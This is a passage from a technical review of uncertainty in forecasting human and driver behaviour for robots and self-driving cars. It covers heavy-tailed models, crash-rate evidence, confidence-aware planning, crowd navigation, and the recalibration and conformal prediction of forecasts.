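The cause is a shortage of examples. With 10,000 comparable trajectories and a δ of 0.001, only ten should lie outside the region, so those ten largely determine where its edge goes. With a δ of 10^-8, almost certainly none would lie outside. Even with a million artificial points from a plain Gaussian, the method was accurate only down to a δ of about 0.001.

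Cheng and colleagues then varied the amount of driving data and recorded the lowest δ at which the method was still reasonably accurate. Ten times as much data lowered this limit by about a factor of ten. If that trend continues to a δ of 10^-8, the method would need trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. This projection goes far beyond the data, although a theoretical minimum for the number of examples grows in much the same way as δ falls.

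Other methods had related limits. Scenario optimisation, which draws a region around previously observed trajectories, reached a δ of only about 10^-4 with 40,000 trajectories. Generative models took 0.05 seconds to produce each sample trajectory, so the 10^8 samples needed for a δ of 10^-8 would take almost two months. Faster computers would reduce that time, but more samples wouldn't reveal behaviour that the model failed to learn.

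An accurate region might also be too large to use. Cheng and colleagues drew one that extended five standard deviations from a car's expected path, which corresponds to a δ of about 10^-7 under the Gaussian. It spread into the neighbouring lanes because drivers who normally stay in their lane occasionally swerve out of it. A self-driving car that avoided the whole region would have trouble driving alongside other cars. They therefore suggest combining learned predictions with rules about what drivers will not do, such as pretending to yield to a merging car and then speeding up to hit it.

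### A distribution with heavier tails

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, looked for a formula that better describes the rare deviations. They wanted to simulate traffic for testing self-driving cars, and simulated drivers crash too seldom if their behaviour varies too little.

They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead from the previous 2.4 seconds of traffic. The network gives an expected acceleration ŷ and a standard deviation γ̂, its estimate of how widely the actual acceleration y will vary. The normalised residual is the error measured in predicted standard deviations:

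(y − ŷ) / γ̂

Let δ now be the probability that this residual is larger than a threshold σ in either direction. The proposed shifted power law is

|σ| = a(δ^k − 1)

where a is positive and sets the scale, and k is negative and controls how slowly large deviations become rarer. Subtracting 1 is the "shift". It ensures that δ is 1 when σ is zero, since every nonzero residual exceeds a threshold of zero. Solving for the probability gives

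δ = (1 + |σ|/a)^(1/k)

For the Waymo data, a is 4.111 and k is −0.230. The probability of a residual beyond 5 is (1 + 5/4.111)^(−1/0.230), or about 3.1%. For acceleration along the road at highD location 1, a is 2.210 and k is −0.223, which gives 0.5%. Under a standard Gaussian, the probability is 5.7 × 10^-7, or about 0.00006%.

The difference grows at larger thresholds. Doubling an already large threshold divides the probability by about 20 under the Waymo fit, but doubling it from 5 to 10 under the Gaussian divides the probability by more than 10^16.

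Chen and colleagues fitted the law to recordings from Germany, the United States, China and several other countries. R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, averaged 0.976 for automated vehicles, with a low of 0.864, and 0.972 for human drivers, with a low of 0.741. Seven of the nine automated datasets come from cars with driver assistance, mostly adaptive cruise control, so they are weak evidence about self-driving cars.

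To test the tails, the researchers divided the observed share of residuals beyond 5 by the share that each distribution predicted. The ratio averaged 7.1 × 10^4 for the Gaussian, an underestimate of more than four orders of magnitude, and 0.88 for the power law. The power law had larger errors in some individual cases. For sideways acceleration at one intersection, the ratio was 0.167, so the power law overestimated the share sixfold.

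Residuals beyond 5 occur too often to be near-crashes, though Chen and colleagues describe such deviations as rare and high-risk. The network makes five predictions a second, so a probability of 0.5% means one such residual every 40 seconds, and 3.1% means one about every six seconds. On a quiet road, where the network expects almost no change in acceleration, a light touch on the brake could exceed the threshold. These percentages therefore can't be compared with the δ of 10^-8 per ten seconds, which concerns where a car ends up.

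### Thin tails or too small a spread

Chen and colleagues used a fixed Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 instead of fitting one to the residuals. This is a fair comparison only if the network predicts the spread correctly, so the average of 7.1 × 10^4 does not by itself show that the Gaussian has the wrong shape.

Suppose that accelerations are Gaussian, but the network predicts half the true standard deviation. A residual of 5 predicted standard deviations is then only 2.5 true standard deviations from the mean, and 1.2% of residuals are larger in magnitude. That is more than 20,000 times the share the fixed Gaussian predicts, even though the assumed Gaussian shape is correct.

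We can detect this error with Chebyshev's inequality. If the network predicts the spread correctly, the average squared residual is 1. A residual beyond 5 has a square of at least 25, so at most 4% of residuals can be that large, whatever the distribution's shape.

Multiplying the average ratio by the two-tailed Gaussian probability of 5.7 × 10^-7 gives an observed share of about 4.1%, just over the limit. However, the published figures don't match that probability, and they suggest that the researchers counted one tail of the Gaussian but both tails of the data. For the Waymo data, the power law's ratio of 0.984 implies that 3.1% of residuals were beyond 5. Dividing this by the Gaussian's ratio of 115,574 gives a Gaussian probability of about 2.7 × 10^-7, close to the one-tailed figure of 2.9 × 10^-7. Figures for other datasets suggest the same mismatch. If so, the average share is about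 2.0%, which is within the limit, and the reported underestimate is about twice what it should be.

Some individual datasets exceed the limit whether the Gaussian figure covers one tail or both. In MicroSimACC, which records Toyota Corollas with adaptive cruise control, the share beyond 5 standard deviations is 15% on the one-tail reading and 30% on the two-tail reading. Even at 15%, the true spread must have been at least 1.9 times what the network predicted. For sideways acceleration at highD location 2, the corresponding shares are 5% and 11%.

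The fitted laws give a rough idea of how much each error contributes. When k is between −0.5 and 0, the variance of the residuals under the law is

2a² / ((1/|k| − 1)(1/|k| − 2))

and its square root, the standard deviation, should be 1. The last column below gives the share of residuals beyond 5 under a Gaussian with the same standard deviation as the fitted law.

| Data | Standard deviation of residuals | Beyond 5, power law | Beyond 5, Gaussian with that spread |
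|---|---|---|---|
| highD location 1, along the road | 1.06 | 0.5% | 0.00025% |
| Waymo | 2.07 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| MicroSimACC | 4.64 | 21% | 28% |

At highD location 1, the predicted spread is nearly right, but the Gaussian underestimates the share of large residuals by a factor of about 2,000, mainly because its tails are too thin. In the Waymo data, the predicted spread is about half what it should be, and correcting it reduces the Gaussian's error at this threshold from a factor of about 55,000 to a factor of two. For MicroSimACC, the corrected Gaussian overestimates the share of large residuals.

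The tails in the Waymo data are still heavier than a Gaussian's. The fitted distribution puts 0.4% of residuals beyond five true standard deviations, about 7,000 times the Gaussian share. Underestimating the spread and assuming Gaussian tails both make a car overconfident. Multiplying every predicted standard deviation by the same number can correct the spread, but not the shape of the tails.

Chen and colleagues describe the network's uncertainty estimates as well calibrated because the residuals had similar distributions whether it predicted one step ahead or several. But the predicted spread could be too small by the same factor in both cases.

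The power law also can't hold for arbitrarily rare deviations. Four of the 27 fits have a k below −0.5, which implies an infinite variance, but tyres and engines limit how hard a real car can brake or accelerate. At highD location 1, a δ of 10^-8 corresponds to 132 predicted standard deviations. If the predicted standard deviation were 0.1 metres per second squared, the deviation would be about 13 metres per second squared, which is harder than an ordinary car can brake. The law describes moderately rare deviations much better than a standard Gaussian does, but that doesn't justify using it at 10^-8.

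The recordings themselves add uncertainty. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared a public Waymo dataset with their own helicopter footage of robotaxis in Phoenix. The public data, which Waymo had smoothed, contained too few short gaps between vehicles and too few abrupt decelerations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that software changes and differences between cities may explain part of the discrepancy. The Waymo recordings behind the power law come from a related collection, and if they were smoothed in a similar way, the tails would look thinner than they are. Tracking errors can have the opposite effect, because a small jump in a recorded position looks like a sudden acceleration.

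### From simulated drivers to simulated crashes

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the power law produced realistic crash rates. They simulated traffic in which each vehicle's acceleration varied randomly around the network's prediction. With Gaussian variation, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. They would have had about 70 at the real-world rate the researchers used, which was about two per million miles. With the power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, which did not differ significantly from the real-world rate.

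The result for the Gaussian is strong evidence that this simulator varied behaviour too little, but it doesn't show whether the cause was thin tails or too small a spread. The match for the power law is weaker evidence than it seems. If the researchers applied their statistical test as they describe it, the reported result implies a simulation of only about 1.3 million miles, with about four crashes. So few crashes are compatible with any true rate from about 0.8 to 8 per million miles. The researchers also compared simulated German motorways with US crash statistics.

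The simulated rate for automated vehicles was 1.3 per million miles, against a reference range of 0.6 to 1.0. The researchers present the lower rate for automated vehicles as a success for the model. Yet their "risk index", the size of k when a is fixed at 5, was almost the same for automated vehicles (0.209) and human drivers (0.210). The index measures how far vehicles depart from the network's predictions, relative to the predicted spread, but not how dangerous those departures are. A driver who brakes hard but predictably could therefore have a low index.

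### Low crash rates without a proven δ

Waymo reports that its robotaxis drove 271.3 million miles on public roads without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. Waymo's count includes crashes that were someone else's fault, and the benchmark is adjusted for injury crashes that human drivers do not report to the police.

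At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is about 4 × 10^-8 per ten seconds of driving, compared with 2 × 10^-7 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is close to the level Cheng and colleagues wanted, although theirs was for violations rather than injury crashes. Waymo reached it without proving that other drivers stay inside a predicted region.

An independent study supports the finding. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group. They read the crash reports and excluded incidents too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Waymo's rate for the remaining crashes was 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Deciding which crashes to include was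 subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

Part of the difference in injuries arises because robotaxis often drive empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied driverless-car crashes above a fixed severity threshold. Someone was injured in 44% of the crashes where the driverless car had passengers and 14% of those where it was empty, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. Empty cars can't account for the whole reduction, though. Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% less frequent, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

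A car can have few crashes even if its model underestimates rare behaviour. The motorway test required each prediction to hold for two seconds, but Google's car in Mountain View was already making ten predictions a second in 2016. If a driver starts to do something unexpected, a car with enough space and good brakes can avoid harm as long as it notices in time.

For the same reason, a crash rate alone doesn't determine δ. A rate of 4 × 10^-8 per ten seconds could come from a δ of 10^-3 if one violation in 25,000 led to an injury crash, or from a δ of 10^-6 if one in 25 did. A car with the larger δ relies much more on its ability to recover from surprises, and it might do badly on roads with less room to recover. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways.

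A low crash rate does not show that the forecasts are calibrated either, since a car that always exaggerates danger would also avoid crashes. Rear-end crashes offer some evidence about overcaution, because a car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, although with only 13 such crashes the data are also consistent with no difference. These figures are evidence against extreme overcaution, but not evidence that the forecasts are calibrated.

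Crash records also include too few deaths to compare fatality rates reliably. At the human rate in the study by Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of fatalities. Waymo also combines results from many software versions, so a good average doesn't establish that the latest version is as safe as that average.

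Checking calibration directly requires both forecasts and outcomes, and public crash reports don't contain the forecasts. At 20 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 4.9 billion ten-second periods. If its cars had predicted a region for one other driver in each period, with a true δ of 10^-8, about 49 drivers would have left their regions. That is enough to check the overall rate, but not the rate for buses, towed pickups or any other rare kind of road user.

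## Planning with less trust in the model when a person surprises it

A robot may never have enough data to predict rare behaviour accurately, but it can detect when a particular person isn't moving as predicted and leave them more room. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a planner that does this for a small four-rotor drone flying near people on foot. In effect, the planner reserves some probability for behaviour that its model can't explain, and it reserves more when the person departs from the model. The reserve would have needed to grow in the same way for the towed pickup in Phoenix.

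### The noisy-rational model

The planner uses the noisy-rational model, which also appeared in the motorway test. Each action u in situation x has a score Q(x, u) for how well it serves the person's presumed goal. The probability of the action is

P(u | x) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′))

where the sum covers every available action u′. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the actions with the highest score.

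For a walking person, the score is minus the length of the next step, minus the straight-line distance that would remain to the goal. Suppose the goal is 5 metres away and each step covers 1 metre. A step straight towards the goal scores −5 and a step sideways scores about −6.1. The step forward is about 59,000 times as likely as the step sideways when β is 10, but only about 6% more likely when β is 0.05. Standing still also scores −5, because the step length is zero and 5 metres remain, so the model doesn't treat a pause as a surprise.

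Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient because a low value describes someone who acts almost at random. Fisac and colleagues instead interpret it as confidence in the robot's model of the person. A person who walks around a coffee spill is acting sensibly, but the detour looks irrational to a robot that doesn't know about the spill. Here, a low β means that the robot's model of goals and obstacles doesn't explain the person's movements.

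Lowering β can't correct every error in the model. The action with the highest score remains the most probable at any positive β, so no value of β describes people who consistently prefer a different action. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) found such a preference among drivers who chose a safer but suboptimal action. The noisy-rational model could not explain their choice, and a model that included attitudes to risk predicted it better.

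### How two surprises change the forecast

The robot doesn't know β, so it gives a probability to each of about ten possible values. After every observed action, it multiplies the probability of each β by the probability which that β gave to the action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = P(u | x; β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′) b(β′)

A simple example has two values of β and five actions. Under high β, the expected action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the other four has 0.025. Under low β, each of the five has a probability of 0.2. The robot starts with a probability of 0.9 on high β, so it gives the expected action a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

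Then the person does something else. High β gave that action 0.025 and low β gave it 0.2, so the new probability of high β is

(0.9 × 0.025) / (0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.53

A second surprise lowers it to 0.12.

| | Probability of high β | Probability that the next action is the expected one | Probability that the next three all are |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| After one surprise | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
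| After two surprises | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Each surprise divides the odds of high β by eight, and each expected action multiplies them by 4.5. Three expected actions after the two surprises would therefore raise the probability of high β to 0.93.

A long run of predictable behaviour can make the robot slow to react. If the person began with ten expected actions, it would then take nine surprises to make low β more likely than high β. To prevent this, Fisac and colleagues even out the probabilities slightly between observations, which gives older evidence less weight. If this keeps the probability of low β at 5% or more, two surprises always reduce the probability of high β to 23% or less.

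How quickly the robot reacts also depends on how often it observes the person. The update treats each observation as separate evidence, so a robot that samples one sidestep ten times may count it as ten surprises.

### From the forecast to a flight path

To predict further ahead, the robot applies the action probabilities to the person's current position, then to every position the person could have reached. This produces a map of where the person might be at each future moment. The map is a narrow band leading to the goal when β is high, but it spreads in many directions when β is low, because much more of the probability goes to positions off the expected path.

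The planner searches for an efficient route and rejects any point where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. It counts a collision if the drone enters a square with 0.3-metre sides centred on the person. The planner enlarges this zone by the maximum distance that wind and the drone's own dynamics could push the drone off course, which a method called FaSTrack calculates in advance.

The 1% limit applies to each moment, not to the whole flight, so a path with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass even though its total collision probability could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic, but argue that the robot can correct its path as new predictions arrive. The limit is only as accurate as the human model, and in the tests on recorded traffic, such models were badly wrong about rare behaviour. Unlike methods with statistical coverage guarantees,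 the planner does not check its stated probabilities against outcomes.

A wider forecast doesn't always make this rule more cautious, because it can spread the probability so thinly that every point looks safe. Suppose a person is equally likely to be anywhere within 3 metres of some point, an area of about 28 square metres. The chance that they are inside any particular 0.3-metre square is then only 0.3%, so the planner could send the drone straight through the area.

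### Tests with recorded walks and a real robot

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They then replayed the walks in a simulation with a quadcopter and compared their planner with two others that kept β fixed, one at 10 and one at 0.05. They measured how close the drone came to the person and how long it took to reach its goal.

In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal in the robot's model. All three planners performed similarly, so estimating β did no harm when the model was right. In the second, people had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. The planner that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. The planner with a β of 0.05 may have come closer because its forecast was spread too thinly, as in the example above.

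In the third setting, people walked to two goals the robot knew about and then back to the start, which it did not know was a goal. The three planners kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

These results support adjusting β over fixing it at either extreme, though a moderate fixed value might have performed better than the extremes. They don't show that the 1% limit was accurate. If each of 48 flights had a 1% chance of a collision, there would be no collisions about 62% of the time. The people's movements were also recorded beforehand, so they could not react to the drone. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration separate from the comparison.

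In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) developed the method further in the real world. They estimated β and the person's goal together, and represented the possible futures with 8,192 simulated walkers, which a graphics processor moved in parallel. In a timing test, their system made about 125 forecasts a second for one person, 300 times as many as a basic version on an ordinary processor.

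The researchers' wheeled robot then moved among up to five people in a room measuring 9.6 by 5.4 metres, at speeds of up to 1.1 metres per second. At first it was too cautious, because people's predicted positions filled most of the free space. The researchers solved this by ruling out fast walking for anyone the camera detected as stationary. This made the robot more useful but brought back the problem of the missing outcome, because a person who is standing still can suddenly set off, and the robot gives that almost no probability until the camera detects movement.

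Lu and colleagues saw some near misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people behaving differently from the model's predictions. They also found that people often changed course in response to the robot, which made them harder to predict.

### Why a robot can freeze in a crowd

The overcautious robot had a version of the freezing robot problem described in *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010). In a sufficiently complex environment, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

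*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes a common forecasting method that assumes each person keeps walking at the same velocity, apart from random changes. The predicted region for each person grows with every step into the future, and the regions for several people soon block every path. Uncertainty seems to be the obvious cause of the blocked paths, and more precise forecasts do help in a sparse crowd.

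But Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty has little to do with the problem. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, but a robot with perfect forecasts would still face it. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, and a row of people is coming towards it shoulder to shoulder. The robot still has no gap to pass through. As more people enter a fixed area, their paths leave less of it free.

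People get through such crowds because they make room for each other. A forecast that fixes everyone's path before the robot has chosen its own leaves out this accommodation. Trautman and Krause therefore predict the paths of the robot and the people together. Their model multiplies the separate forecasts by a factor for each pair at each moment:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, α sets how strongly they avoid each other, and h sets how far apart they try to stay. With an α of 0.99 and an h of half a metre, the factor is 0.01 when they are in the same place, 0.40 at half a metre and 0.99 at 1.5 metres. This makes a joint forecast in which the robot runs into the row of people very unlikely. A forecast in which two people move apart slightly and the robot passes between them is much more likely, even if neither person would otherwise have moved. The robot follows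 its own path from the most probable joint forecast.

Trautman warns against assuming that everyone will give way, because a robot that did so would be "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. In the joint model, the robot is also expected to make room. If someone keeps walking straight at it, the evidence eventually outweighs the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around them.

Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version of the joint model performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. *Frozone* (2020) reports that steering robots away from places where they are likely to freeze made freezing less frequent but could not prevent it without people's help.

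The planner of Fisac and colleagues does not model cooperation, since it assumes that the person does not react to the robot. If someone steps aside to let the robot through, the step counts as a surprise because it leads away from their presumed goal. The estimate of β falls and the forecast widens. The robot may then become more hesitant just after the person has made room for it.

### Counting on a driver to give way

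A self-driving car can use people's reactions more deliberately. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) observed in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that cars which only try to stay out of other drivers' way become defensive and hard to read. Their planner predicts how a driver would respond to each possible manoeuvre, and picks the manoeuvre that, together with the response, gives the best result for the car. It approximates the driver as someone who maximises a reward function estimated from examples of human driving.

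The planner produced several tactics that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to make the driver move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the driver to go first. A user study suggested that it could get the intended reactions from real people.

Overconfidence is especially dangerous when a car merges into a small gap, because the manoeuvre is safe only if the driver behind brakes. A car that stays in its lane is safe unless the driver next to it does something unusual. With the losses from the braking example, merging is worthwhile only if the chance that the driver won't yield is below 2%. An estimate of 1% when the true chance is 10% would lead to losses as large as in Ermon's example, but here the car's own manoeuvre would create the danger. Google's car in Mountain View also relied on another driver to yield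 when it pulled out in front of the bus.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) reduced the car's reliance on the other driver by adding a penalty for inconveniencing them. In simulations, a planner without the penalty merged into a small gap and forced the driver to brake. With a large enough penalty, it left enough space for the driver to maintain speed. The penalty was meant to make the car courteous, but the extra space would also give both cars more time to react if the prediction was wrong.

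The car can also try to work out what kind of driver it faces. Fisac and colleagues suggest estimating β together with the driver's type, such as distracted, cautious or aggressive. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) had the car test the driver, for example by inching forward at an intersection to see whether it could go through. They found that this estimated driving style or attention significantly better than passive observation did.

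The benefit of such a test depends on how well the car can interpret the response. Suppose that 10% of drivers are distracted and won't yield, while all attentive drivers will. The car would have to wait, because 10% is above the 2% threshold. It nudges towards the next lane instead, and the driver behind slows down. If 90% of attentive drivers and 10% of distracted ones slow down after a nudge, the chance that this driver is distracted falls to

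(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 1.2%

and the car can merge. But if 30% of distracted drivers happen to slow down at that moment for other reasons, the correct figure is 3.6%, and the car should still wait. A car that used the first set of numbers on a road where the second was true would merge too often, with evidence that seemed to justify it.

Some planners also discard part of the uncertainty they have measured. *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021) estimates the probability that a driver will yield, then uses a threshold of 0.85 to choose a model of that driver. If the probability is 0.86, the planner uses the model for drivers who yield. Unless that model allows for a change of mind, the plan ignores the remaining 14% chance that the driver won't yield, which is seven times the level at which merging stops being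 worthwhile in the example above.

Drivers' reactions can also change with experience. In an online study in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), people repeatedly chose whether to yield to an autonomous car or pass it. Across three driving scenarios, they passed the car significantly more often by the end than at the beginning. People who drove in person learned to anticipate the car and avoid its attempts to slow them down. If a forecast of yielding were calibrated on first encounters, the car's own tactics would therefore make the forecast overconfident as people got to know the car.

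### Recent planners that adjust their caution

*Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of adjustable caution to drivers' intentions. Its method, UAMP, predicts whether each nearby driver will keep the same speed, accelerate, slow down, or change lanes to the left or right. It measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero if one action is certain and highest if all five are equally likely. It then averages the entropies, giving closer vehicles more weight, and calls the result ε.

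During training, UAMP considers alternatives to the predicted probabilities that move up to a share ε of the probability from some outcomes to others, and values each situation by the worst of them. The car therefore learns to be more cautious when drivers' intentions are unclear. The researchers compared UAMP with five other methods in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on roads with two, three and four lanes. They reported significantly better safety and comfort with no loss of efficiency. The human drivers were simulated, with aggressive, normal and cautious styles, so the test does not show how well the method would work with real people.

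Entropy also measures sharpness, not calibration. The braking example shows what would happen if a car applied the same adjustment directly to a two-outcome forecast. Ermon's car gives a cut-in a probability of 0.01, which has an entropy of 0.056. The worst case is then 0.066, well above the threshold of 0.02, so the car brakes and avoids the crashes. But if the software had been even more overconfident and had put the probability at 0.001, the worst case would be only 0.009 and the car would not brake. A car with perfectly calibrated forecasts would brake whenever the chance of a cut-in was above about 1 in 400, although the right threshold would be 1 in 50.

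Researchers have also tested similar methods on physical robots that work beside people. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Busellato, Cunico and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to forecast the position of a person's hand, along with a variance for each future position. A robot arm kept farther from the hand when the variance was higher. The researchers tested the arm first with a mock hand that another robot moved in exactly repeatable ways, and then with people. The paper reports that the arm entered the safety zone around the hand an order of magnitude less often than with existing methods.

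Busellato and colleagues describe the variance as epistemic uncertainty, but a network that learns a variance from its prediction errors mainly captures how much hand movements varied in the training data, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If a worker moves in a way the network has never encountered, the variance may stay low and the arm may stay close. An estimate of β would not give advance warning either, but it would fall once the hand departed from the forecast.

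## Correcting a forecaster's confidence after training

Forecasts of other road users are overconfident partly because of how engineers train the networks that make them. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* that the usual training method scores a network by the probability it gives to the path a vehicle actually took. The score is highest when the forecast puts all of its probability on that path. This logarithmic score penalizes false confidence on new cases, but training repeats the same recorded paths, so the network can learn to forecast too small a spread. Most forecasting networks also receive only the most likely position of each vehicle from the sensors, without the sensors' uncertainty.

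Ivanovic and colleagues changed the training. Engineers can instead leave the trained network alone and correct its output, using recorded cases held back from training. Recalibration adjusts the network's probabilities. Conformal prediction adds a region around the forecast and bases the region's size on past errors, using the network's probabilities only as a guide or not at all.

### Temperature scaling

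The simplest recalibration method, temperature scaling, adjusts every forecast using one number, the temperature T. For a yes/no event with forecast p, it divides the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by T. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it towards 0 or 1. Engineers choose the T that gives the highest probability to what happened in the held-back cases.

The forecast of Ermon's car, 0.01, has log-odds of −4.60. Dividing that by a T of 2.09 gives −2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1, so the car now brakes.

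The same T would also raise a forecast of 0.001 to 0.035, which is above the braking threshold of 0.02. If 0.001 was already accurate for those drivers, the car would now brake for them needlessly. A T fitted to both groups would be a compromise that is wrong for each. Temperature scaling also keeps yes/no forecasts in the same order, so it can't help a car tell careful drivers from aggressive ones.

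For a forecast of position, the method multiplies every predicted variance by one number. If the forecast is Gaussian, the best number is the average of the squared errors, with each error measured in predicted standard deviations before squaring. That number is about 4.3 for the Waymo recordings that Chen and colleagues used, but the corrected forecast's tails would still be too thin.

### Learning a map from stated to observed quantiles

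The method of Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon can change the shape of a forecast as well as its width. Suppose a network forecasts how far the car ahead will travel in the next two seconds. The method has three steps:

1. For each held-back case, record the probability that the forecast gave to distances up to the actual one. If the car travelled exactly as far as the stated 5% quantile, record 0.05.
2. For each level p, find the share of cases with a recorded value of p or less. Call this share R(p). If the network is calibrated, R(p) equals p.
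3. Fit a curve to R that never decreases, and replace each probability F in a new forecast with R(F).

If the actual distance fell below the stated 1% quantile in 5% of the held-back cases, then R(0.01) is 0.05, and the stated 1% quantile becomes the corrected 5% quantile. If the stated 1% and 5% quantiles were 17 and 20 metres, a following car that plans for the 5% quantile would now plan for 17 metres instead of 20.

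Like quantile regression, the map needs examples wherever it makes a correction, so it can't correct the forecast for very rare outcomes. The same map also applies to every vehicle, so if the network is overconfident about buses and underconfident about cars, the two errors can cancel out and leave R(p) close to p.

### A test of recalibrated forecasts in planning

In *CCTR* (AAAI 2024), Cao, Chen and colleagues tried to fit the correction to the situation. They first added a training term that pulls the predicted variance towards the actual squared error. They then trained a small second network to choose a scaling factor for each forecast, based on the vehicle's speed and acceleration, its distance to its neighbours, the number of cars around it and the road layout. About 13% of the factors were below 1, which made those forecasts narrower.

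The researchers used Argoverse, a collection of recorded traffic, and forecast three seconds of movement from the previous two. They passed the forecasts to two planners, one that searches for a collision-free path and one that learned to imitate human drivers. They measured planning error as the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. The results for ED-LSTM, one of the five forecasting networks, were as follows.

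| Correction | Error of search planner | Error of imitation planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.63 | 3.47 |
| One temperature for all forecasts | 6.73 | 2.70 |
| Map of quantiles | 6.60 | 2.47 |
| Blend of corrected and uncorrected forecasts | 5.55 | 2.31 |
| CCTR | 4.60 | 2.15 |

CCTR reduced the search planner's error by 47%, and even a single temperature reduced it by 22%. The network's average error in predicting positions was the same with and without CCTR, so the improvement must have come from the change in its stated uncertainty. The results were similar for the other four networks.

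The paper's calibration figures are harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues report an ECE of 0.157 for the uncorrected network and 0.134 for CCTR, and conclude that the networks were overconfident because their curves lie below the diagonal. But their definition counts a case at level p only if the vehicle's position is below the predicted p-quantile in both of two directions. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated and its errors in the two directions are independent, this happens with probability p², not p. Its curve would lie below the diagonal, and its ECE would be about 0.167, worse than the uncorrected network's. So if the researchers computed the figures as they defined them, the figures don't show that the networks were overconfident or that the corrections improved their calibration.

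The planning result also does not measure safety, because the study did not count crashes, although a path close to the human driver's is probably reasonable. The planners treated an oval of one standard deviation as the area where another vehicle might be. Ivanovic and colleagues note that such an oval contains the true position only 39% of the time, even when a two-dimensional Gaussian forecast is perfectly calibrated.

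### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, engineers choose the coverage they want and calculate the size of the region from it. In the split version, they train the forecaster on one part of the data and use it to predict n other cases. They record the error in each case, such as the distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.

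Now a new case arrives, with an error that nobody knows yet. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. (This ignores ties.) The chance that it ranks among the k smallest is therefore k / (n + 1). For a violation probability of at most δ, k must satisfy

k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − δ

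and the smallest whole number that does so is

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The k-th smallest of the old errors becomes the radius of the region around the new prediction.

With 99 past cases and a δ of 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9, or 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.4 metres, the car draws a circle with a radius of 1.4 metres around the position it predicts, and the other vehicle has a 90% probability of being inside it. This holds whether the errors are Gaussian or heavy-tailed, and even if the forecaster is bad, although its larger errors produce a larger circle. For a choice among a few options, the same ranking produces a set of options instead of a circle, and a robot can ask a person for help when the set contains more than one.

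The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the engineers might have collected. A set with unusually small errors gives too small a radius. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a formula for this risk. With 99 cases and a δ of 0.1, the formula gives about a 6% chance that the true coverage is below 85%. Larger sets make such a shortfall less likely.

### Why a very small δ needs so many cases

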